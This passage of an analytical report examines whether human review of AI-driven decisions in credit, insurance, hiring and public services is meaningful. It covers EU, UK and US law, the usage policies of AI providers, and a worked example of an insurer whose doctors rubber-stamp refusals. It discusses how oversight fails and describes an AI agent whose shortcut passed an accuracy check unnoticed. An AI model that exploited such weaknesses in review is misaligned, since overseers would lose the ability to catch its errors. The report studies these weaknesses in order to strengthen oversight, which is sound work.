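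The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was low. The judges also saw a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender that made the formal decision might not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, could deny having made a decision.

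This test depends on how much the score influences the outcome, whatever the qualities of the person who receives it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could satisfy the EU AI Act's human-oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

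A lender can have good reasons to draw strongly on a score. The court set no acceptance rate above which a score becomes the decision, and as with VioGén, such a rate could not separate sensible use from blind deference. A lender would have to show how its staff handle cases where the score conflicts with the rest of the file.

The EDPS suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should, as a precaution, presume that the system is in effect making the decisions and design their oversight accordingly. This is advice on good practice, not an interpretation of the law.

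### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public services. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

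These articles expressly cover information, competence and authority. A court might read "support" as including enough time for each case. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources (*Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*), and an employer could cite that freedom to defend a heavy caseload.

Neither article applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them just before that date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so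 providers still have no official standard for human oversight.

The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures that support its development, and under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need not guarantee any particular level. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to spare smaller businesses the burden. The competence requirement for people overseeing high-risk systems will still apply from 2027.

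Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The checks need to be separate because a second reviewer who simply follows the first catches no more errors. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm half of the false matches, two who judge independently would both confirm only a quarter. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may lead to someone being detained.

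Providers may also exempt a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers decide for themselves, before the system goes on sale, whether it qualifies, and that people can still rely too much on a tool meant only to support them.

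### The weakness of a duty to be aware

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt the requirement will achieve much as it stands.

One problem is that the duty falls on the provider, while the deployer controls many causes of the bias, including the caseload, the training and what happens to staff who make mistakes. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The experiments described earlier give some support to warnings, but a clinician with one minute per file is still short of time however much she knows about automation bias. A provider might nonetheless think a paragraph in the manual is enough.

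Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for a stricter reading. In their view, Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so measures against automation bias should actually reduce that bias. They also argue that deployers should share this duty, because Article 26 requires them to choose competent people and support them. This is a plausible reading of the two articles together, but it goes beyond their literal wording.

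Enforcement would be hard even on that reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and regulators can rarely tell from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it. Re-running the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the staff had been told and check the time stamps for decisions made too fast.

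An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is numerical evidence of unfairness, but inviting one more woman would close the gap, and the overseer may reasonably judge that the process was fair. The provider's threshold doesn't bind her, because EU discrimination law has its own tests.

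Planted errors could ease both problems of proof, because a few hundred results would be much better evidence of how a review process works than one disputed decision. Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing each oversight scheme as a possible gold standard, though they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost. They would settle for technical standards that refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified.

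Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that the duty in Article 14 addresses people who trust algorithms too much, but not people who distrust them too much. Providers could comply by designing systems that encourage reviewers to doubt the output, which might lead them to overturn good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power to machines. If so, that preference harms people when reviewers overturn correct decisions about them.

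### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The UK took a different route when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework based on safeguards.

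A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act leaves that phrase largely undefined, although anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on which cases qualify. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a fuller test in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March. The reviewer should:

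- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

A reviewer should check every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's part in each one. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement.

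In the draft's example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But the example leaves out what matters most in practice, which is whether the manager asked the employee about possible reasons, such as a broken lift or a sick child, or just looked at the number of late arrivals and signed.

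These criteria were not yet final in late 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reported that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions was in preparation in October.

The same phrase now governs police decisions, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act. The EDPS describes HART, a tool Durham police deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final choice between custody and rehabilitation but often followed its rating. Under the current wording, a court reviewing such a system would have to examine how officers used the rating, because their legal power to ignore it would not be enough to show that they had made a meaningful decision.

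Where the law tightly restricts automated decisions, deployers can easily get around it by adding a nominal reviewer. The British approach gives them less reason to do so. A deployer could openly automate the routine cases and give its reviewers time for the doubtful ones, which fits the evidence on rare errors better than a brief look at every case. But reviewers may then attend mostly to people who contest a decision, and many people with good grounds to do so never do.

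In practice, human review seems to fall short of either model. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

### The United States: state by state

The US has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. California's privacy rules come closest. Regulators finalised them in 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. That part covers significant decisions on matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. It gives people the right to be notified, to get information and, in many cases, to opt out.

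The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if its human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, which would have included many recommendation systems. Under the final version, a business with a qualifying reviewer does not have to give the applicant any of these rights, so the quality of the review matters more.

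California's test covers information, competence and authority, like the European guidelines, but is clearer that reviewers must look beyond the AI's output. A clerk who understands a risk score but reads nothing else would fail the test. But a business could give a clerk ninety seconds per case and still argue that she had analysed everything relevant.

Several states have separate rules for health insurance. Since January 2025, a California law has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical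 judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Arizona's wording addresses the formal signature, since a director who signs a batch of refusals has not reviewed them individually. Proving that she relied solely on the software would be harder. State insurance laws also leave large gaps. They generally do not govern Medicare, so the surgeon's patient in the WISeR pilot depends on CMS's own requirement of clinician review. They also do not cover the health plans that many employers fund themselves.

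Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It gave people a chance to appeal adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance, with human review "if technically feasible", but did not define what the reviewer had to know or do. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 while businesses and consumer groups argued over rewriting it. The 2024 text may no longer match what Colorado requires, so a deployer there should check for later amendments.

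### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, whose study of 41 policies appeared in the first section, thinks that better definitions would not solve the main problem. He set out his argument in 2022 in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. It has four steps:

1. Policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes and biases, whether they restrict full automation, protect human discretion or demand meaningful involvement.
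2. People can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often do no better when the system explains itself.
3. An agency can nevertheless point to its reviewers as a safeguard, which makes a flawed or controversial system seem acceptable.
4. When the system does harm, the reviewer takes the blame in place of the agency that adopted it and the company that built it.

Green concludes that governments should replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then examine the agency's case and could reject it. Under such a rule, CMS could not have started the WISeR pilot until it showed how many wrong refusals the pilot's clinicians catch.

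The second step does not hold in every case. The Allegheny child-welfare workers and the second readers in Sossavi's breast screening study caught many errors, while most of the bail judges made matters worse. But Green's main proposal needs only the weaker premise that review sometimes helps and sometimes harms. If so, an agency that relies on review should have to find out which applies to its own staff.

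The third step depends on what agencies would do without these policies. If a requirement for human review makes a bad system politically acceptable, removing the requirement might stop the system. But the agency might also keep running it with nobody checking it, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with MIDAS. The fourth step describes a real pattern, and the prosecution of Uber's safety driver is a partial example. Lawmakers could address that pattern directly by making deployers liable for how they set up a review.

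A different reply is that a reviewer who rarely catches errors may still be useful in the other roles that Crootof and colleagues identify. This justifies having a person in the process, but not telling the public that her review makes the decisions accurate.

Johann Laux takes a middle position in a 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust". He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and proposes to constrain them as democracies constrain officials, through principles that include collective decisions, periodic mandates and a duty to give reasons. Unlike Green's proposal, this keeps the human overseer central and adds checks on her.

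Prior approval also has limits. A public hearing cannot catch an error in a single case, such as a page missing from an application, and a system that worked well at approval can fail when its data change. The approving body could also start approving systems with little scrutiny, since its members would face long documents, few obvious errors and pressure to let money-saving projects proceed. Green's proposal is most convincing as an addition to case-by-case review, because it would require someone to measure whether that review works.

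### Pay and workload

The table compares the legal tests with the five conditions. "Yes" means the text or official guidance addresses the condition, even if only in general terms.

| Legal test | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as "support" | Yes | No |
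| UK Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | Yes | Yes | Review must come before the decision takes effect | Yes | No |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| California law on medical necessity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Colorado's 2024 text | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these tests limits how many cases a reviewer handles or regulates how her employer pays her. Her authority to override the AI can also be weaker than the table suggests, because none of the tests expressly protects her from a manager who penalizes her for an honest override.

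Older laws show that legislators can regulate both pay and workload. Federal rules for most private health plans in the US forbid insurers to base a claims reviewer's hiring, pay or promotion on how likely she is to support denials. The rules directly address her incentive to deny claims, though an insurer could still reward her for working quickly.

The rules for American laboratories that screen cervical smears go further. Congress tightened them in 1988, after press reports that overworked screeners were missing cancers. A person examining slides by eye may screen at most 100 in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, or nearly five minutes per slide. The laboratory must set a limit for each screener based on her performance, recheck at least 10% of the cases she finds negative, and have her tested every year on slides whose answers the examiners already know. It may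 not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target.

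## Acceptable-use terms that require a human decision

Companies that supply AI models could set limits like those on smear screening by contract, without legislation. The large providers already attach acceptable-use terms to their models, and a deployer that breaks the terms can lose access. The terms apply wherever the provider sells the model, so they cover US employers and insurers that aren't subject to any general law on automated decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require some human involvement in high-stakes decisions. None of them caps caseloads or regulates reviewers' pay, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, specifies in some detail who the reviewer must be and what she must be able to do.

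### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, sets requirements for what it calls a "High-risk AI Recommendation". This means a recommendation in one of eleven areas:

- legal: advice on a person's rights or on a specific case, and documents for them to sign or file
- medical: diagnosis, treatment and the interpretation of symptoms or test results
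- finance: personal investment and tax advice
- credit: lending decisions and the credit scores behind them
- insurance: pricing, claims, coverage and prior authorisation
- housing: rental and purchase applications, evictions and foreclosures
- employment: hiring, pay, shifts, appraisal and dismissal
- education and credentials: admissions, decisive exams, professional licences and misconduct findings
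- healthcare access: waiting lists and eligibility for care
- public benefits and services: eligibility and amounts
- legal status and adjudication: civil and administrative cases, immigration and asylum

A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before the deployer passes it on as advice or acts on it. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The deployer must also tell the person affected that it used AI.

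A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. This requirement guards against reviewers who can't recognise an error, like the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram study. Anthropic doesn't say how narrow a field is. A family doctor could review a refusal of knee surgery if the field is medicine, but perhaps not if it is orthopaedics.

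A reviewer who can only sign off on decisions does not satisfy the authority clause. The clause would not have helped the US immigration officers whose supervisors reversed their decisions to release people, because those officers formally had the authority to override the tool. Anthropic's rule also requires review before a decision takes effect. A deployer that relied only on later audits would break it, as would a system like Michigan's MIDAS, which took money from people's wages before anyone had looked at their cases.

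However it is interpreted, "meaningfully" rules out batch signatures like those at Cigna. The policy gives no guidance on how much review is enough between that and reading the whole file. A deployer can borrow a definition from the European guidelines or the ICO's draft, but Anthropic doesn't require it to.

The responsibility clause discourages people from blaming the software, but a change in its wording should worry reviewers. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) and *Usage Policy* (2024) both made the business responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the information. The current terms make the qualified person responsible instead. Her employer may still be liable under ordinary law, but under Anthropic's terms, a clinician with one minute per file now bears a responsibility that used to fall on the company that sets her caseload. This is close to what Elish called a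 moral crumple zone.

Telling people that AI was involved in a decision gives them a reason to question it, which is useful when so few appeal. But the deployer doesn't have to give reasons for the decision or explain how to contest it.

### What falls outside the rules

Anthropic also lists uses that don't trigger these requirements. Most are unsurprising, such as giving general information or wellness tips, or explaining a decision a qualified person has already made. Two others could matter a lot in a claims department.

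Claude may draft, research, summarise or analyse internally, as long as its output is not "the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". An insurer could therefore have Claude condense a 40-page file into a paragraph and have a clinician write a refusal from it. On a literal reading, Claude has made no recommendation, so nobody has to review its output or tell the patient about the AI. Yet the clinician depends on Claude as much as if it had recommended the refusal. If Claude missed a scanned letter about physiotherapy, she will miss it too. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in the SCHUFA case by asking how strongly the lender drew on the score.

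The requirements also don't apply when the model follows a fixed rule and exercises no judgment about the individual. Matching a claim's codes to a list of accepted tests looks like a fixed rule, so a deployer might argue that a system built like Cigna's PXDX falls outside the policy, even if it refused thousands of claims a day.

In criminal justice, Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, charge, detain, prosecute, sentence or grant early release, even if an official reviews every one. A bail tool like the one in the mid-Atlantic city would break this rule if it ran on Claude. Yet Claude may recommend refusing someone asylum if a qualified reviewer checks the recommendation, and the policy doesn't explain why review is enough there but not in criminal justice. The bail study gives some reason to doubt judges' decisions to override the algorithm,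 but under a ban judges would also lose the algorithm's advice.

### Why a refusal costs more than an approval

Where the law allows, a deployer may act without human review on a recommendation that is "wholly favorable" to the person. Anthropic limits this exemption to paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Approving six of ten requested physiotherapy sessions is only partly favourable, so it needs a reviewer. The exemption doesn't cover loans, jobs or tenancies. Anthropic gives no reason, but a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it, and offering one applicant a job usually means turning others down.

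The exemption makes refusals more expensive for the deployer. Suppose an insurer pays a doctor $120 an hour, and she needs 20 minutes to review a file properly. The software can approve a claim for almost nothing, but each refusal costs $40 in the doctor's time. Refusing a claim for less than $40 then loses money, even if the refusal is correct. On a $200 claim, the insurer saves $160 if the doctor confirms every refusal, but only $80 on average if she overturns four in ten. The insurer therefore has a reason to approve small claims and those with doubtful grounds for refusal, and to send her only the strongest candidates for refusal. Cigna used to pay for cheap tests for much the same reason.

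This protection weakens as the doctor spends less time on each file. If she spends 30 seconds, the review costs $1, and almost any refusal saves money. Since Anthropic sets no minimum time, an insurer can remove most of its incentive to approve by hurrying its doctors. It could also delay the decision by asking for another document. That request isn't clearly a recommendation about coverage, so it may not need a review.

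Under this exemption, nobody has to check for wrong approvals. An insurer pays for its own wrong approvals and can audit them if it wants to. But a public benefits agency that grants money by mistake may later demand it back from someone who has already spent it.

### How the terms have changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were vaguer about the reviewer or covered fewer decisions. In 2023, Anthropic banned "automated" decisions about a person's credit, job or housing without saying how much human involvement would make them acceptable. It required a professional's review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. The 2024 version extended review to decisions about individuals in more fields, including insurance. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said that the requirements applied to "consumer-facing" outputs, not to dealings between businesses.

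That left it arguable whether the review requirement applied to an insurer whose own doctors were the only people to see Claude's output. Anthropic could have insisted on review because the earlier text, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, still covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". The insurer could have pointed to Anthropic's own announcement.

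The 2026 version settles the question by covering anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, even if only the deployer sees it before acting on it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but for that insurer this one would be a substantial new duty. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts seven broad categories in the old version and eleven areas in the new one, and notes that the new list no longer includes automatically generated journalism.

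An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, saved in November 2025, prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, instead refer to "high-stakes actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The change matters most for AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by operating other software. An agent that files an eviction notice or cancels an insurance policy can do harm at a step that nobody thought of as the decision.

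OpenAI's usage policies don't define human review. In its principles for work with police and security agencies, the company writes that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system, lack the capacity to assess its output, or be unable to understand it. An insurer's doctor faces the same problems, but the usage policies require only that her employer provide "human review".

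Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the loosest of the three. It bans automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains "without human supervision". A manager who monitors refusals on a dashboard and can halt the system is arguably supervising it, even if she never reviews an individual case.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
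|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a human | Recommendations in eleven areas | "High-stakes actions" in areas such as housing, credit, insurance and medicine | Automated decisions that harm individual rights |
| What the human does | "Meaningfully review", with authority to change | "Human review" | "Human supervision" |
| Qualifications | Training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one | A licensed professional for tailored advice that requires a licence | None stated |
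| Telling the person affected | Required | Not stated | Not stated |
| Favourable decisions | Four kinds exempt from review | No express exemption | Not covered, because they do no harm |

### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent's recommendation may rest on dozens of searches, calculations and messages between programs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example from earlier research. Five agents working together had to find the two cities farthest apart from west to east among the US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take a reviewer 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

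A reviewer who checks only the answer can miss serious faults. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare the speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's speeds for the whole group. Those speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

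A claims agent could make a similar mistake by judging a request for knee treatment from one old scan. If the refusal happened to be correct, a reviewer who confirmed it would be right too, and neither she nor her employer would learn that the method was unsound. The agent could then wrongly refuse the next patient, whose scan might be less typical.

Nobody can read every log, and Passi and Singh warn that the explanations a deployer might request from the agent are often incomplete or wrong. They would rather give reviewers a few cues that quickly reveal a failure. One of the laboratory's scientists plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong. A claims screen could similarly show the page of the file behind each finding, so that a clinician could check the finding that decides the case. Cues can also miss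 errors. The same scientist described how a mismatch between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame while the plots still looked plausible.

The people in this study were scientists testing agents, with time to investigate odd results, so the study can't show how often busy claims reviewers would miss such faults. It does show that "review" could mean reading two city names or 7,230 words, and the providers' terms don't specify which. Passi and Singh want deployers to give reviewers time, training and authority, and to insist on access to logs and independent assessment before adopting an agent. Anthropic's policy makes customers responsible for what their agents do but sets no separate standard for reviewing a long run.

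### Pay, time and proof

Like most of the legal tests, the three companies' terms don't cover the reviewer's pay, her caseload or her time per file. They also don't specify what she must see or require the deployer to prove that a review took place. An insurer could pay doctors for each file they close, show them only Claude's summary, and still have qualified people with the authority to change every recommendation. Whether this broke Anthropic's terms would depend on how Anthropic interpreted "meaningfully".

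Anthropic is much more exact about machines than about decisions. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce limits on things like speed and force. A similar rule for decisions might require review software that caps the number of refusals a doctor can sign in an hour, or blocks her signature until she has opened the file. Neither would make her read carefully, but both would work even if her manager wanted the queue cleared quickly.

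### What a provider can see

Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can warn them, limit their access or cut them off. Rijo points out that the new version of the policy allows penalties when the company suspects a violation, whereas the previous version provided for them if it learned of one. This helps because a provider will rarely have proof. OpenAI also monitors use and lets customers appeal its decisions.

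A provider mainly sees the traffic to and from its model. For an insurer, that might be thousands of files and thousands of recommended refusals. The doctor decides on these recommendations afterwards, in the insurer's own software, so the provider can't tell whether she reviewed a file carefully or approved the refusal without reading it. Agents may make some violations easier to detect. If Claude recommends a refusal and sends the letter itself seconds later, the provider may be able to see that nobody could have reviewed it. But the provider would lose that clue if the insurer sent its letters from a separate program.

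Complaints could fill some of the gap. Anthropic gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs, but a deployer that tells a patient it used AI doesn't have to name the model or the company behind it, so she may not know where to complain. The insurer's staff would know more, but the terms offer no protection to an employee who reports her employer. The provider also has a commercial reason to ignore violations, since cutting off a large insurer means losing its business. None of the three policies requires the provider to publish how often it penalises customers for skipping review.

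A powerful customer can also fight back against a provider's terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The designation could make it harder for military contractors to buy Anthropic's products, so refusing was a commercial risk. A provider can hold out when it cares enough, though Anthropic's policy also allows it to tailor restrictions for some government customers. The Pentagon dispute began because the two sides disagreed openly about the terms, whereas an insurer that neglected its reviews would have no reason to tell the provider.

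### An insurer with 30 seconds per refusal

A hypothetical health insurer uses Claude to recommend 10,000 coverage refusals a month. Licensed doctors review each one before the letter goes out and can change it. The insurer employs enough doctors to allow 30 seconds per refusal, and they agree with Claude 99% of the time. The insurer tells patients that it used AI, and believes that it complies with Anthropic's policy.

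The agreement rate can't show whether it does. The doctors override 100 recommendations a month, and very different reviews could produce that number:

| What might be happening | Wrong recommendations | Corrected | Right refusals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, and doctors who find every error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Good AI, and doctors who are right in half of their overrides | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
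| Good AI, and doctors who override at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Poor AI, and doctors who correct only the most obvious errors | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |

If the AI is right 99% of the time, perfect reviewers would agree with it 99% of the time, and so would doctors who reversed its decision on one file in a hundred, chosen at random. In the symbols used earlier, the agreement rate is 1 − *pq* − (1 − *p*)*r*, so we can't work out *p*, *q* and *r* from that rate alone.

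The 30 seconds look more suspicious. At 250 words a minute, a doctor can read 125 words in that time, which is enough for a summary but not for a medical file. But if the doctors can divide their time as they like, they might spend 20 seconds on each of 9,900 clear cases and 17 minutes on each of the 100 doubtful ones. That would be sensible if they could recognise the doubtful ones in 20 seconds.

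A time log would distinguish these patterns. It could record when the doctor opened the file, which pages she viewed and when she signed. Such logs are best at showing that a review could not have happened. They can't show that a doctor with a file open for ten minutes was reading it, and if the insurer set a minimum time, some doctors would leave the file open that long without reading it.

Planted errors would show whether the doctors find mistakes. Suppose the insurer mixes in 200 refusals from closed files that it knows to be wrong, and the doctors correct 60. Their detection rate is about 30%, with a margin of roughly six points either way. The insurer also adds 2,000 refusals that it knows to be right, and the doctors overturn 10, a harmful override rate of 0.5%. If they treat real cases the same way, the 99% agreement rate implies that the AI is wrong about 1.7% of the time, or about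 169 times a month. The doctors correct 51 of these mistakes and wrongly overturn 49 correct refusals, so their review removes a net of about two errors a month.

That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten mistakes in 2,000 cases. The true harmful override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25% to 0.9%. At 0.25% the doctors would remove about 50 errors a month, and at 0.9% they would add about 80. The insurer would need more test cases, or independent doctors to reopen a random sample of real files, before it could say whether review helped. But the test already shows that its doctors miss most wrong refusals, which the insurer could not have learned from the agreement rate. At 30 seconds each, the 2,200 test cases would take the doctors about 18 hours, though preparing them would take much longer.

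Appeals would add evidence from real patients. If one in ten of the roughly 118 patients wrongly refused each month appealed and won, the insurer would see about 12 reversals. That would badly undercount the errors, but the insurer could still check whether its doctors had signed the reversed refusals faster than the rest. If it assigned files at random, it could also check whether one doctor's refusals were reversed more often than her colleagues'. With 12 reversals a month spread over several doctors, it might need a year or more of results to tell carelessness from bad luck.

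This insurer would probably satisfy OpenAI's requirement of "human review" and Google's of "human supervision". Its case under Anthropic's policy is weaker. It is hard to say that a doctor who has 30 seconds per case and misses 70% of wrong refusals is reviewing them meaningfully, though Anthropic sets no threshold for this. A provider could ask its largest claims customers what share of planted errors their reviewers catch, how much review times vary and what share of appeals they lose, all without seeing a patient's file. It would also need an outside auditor to choose the planted cases, because an insurer could raise its detection rate almost at will by planting only obvious errors.
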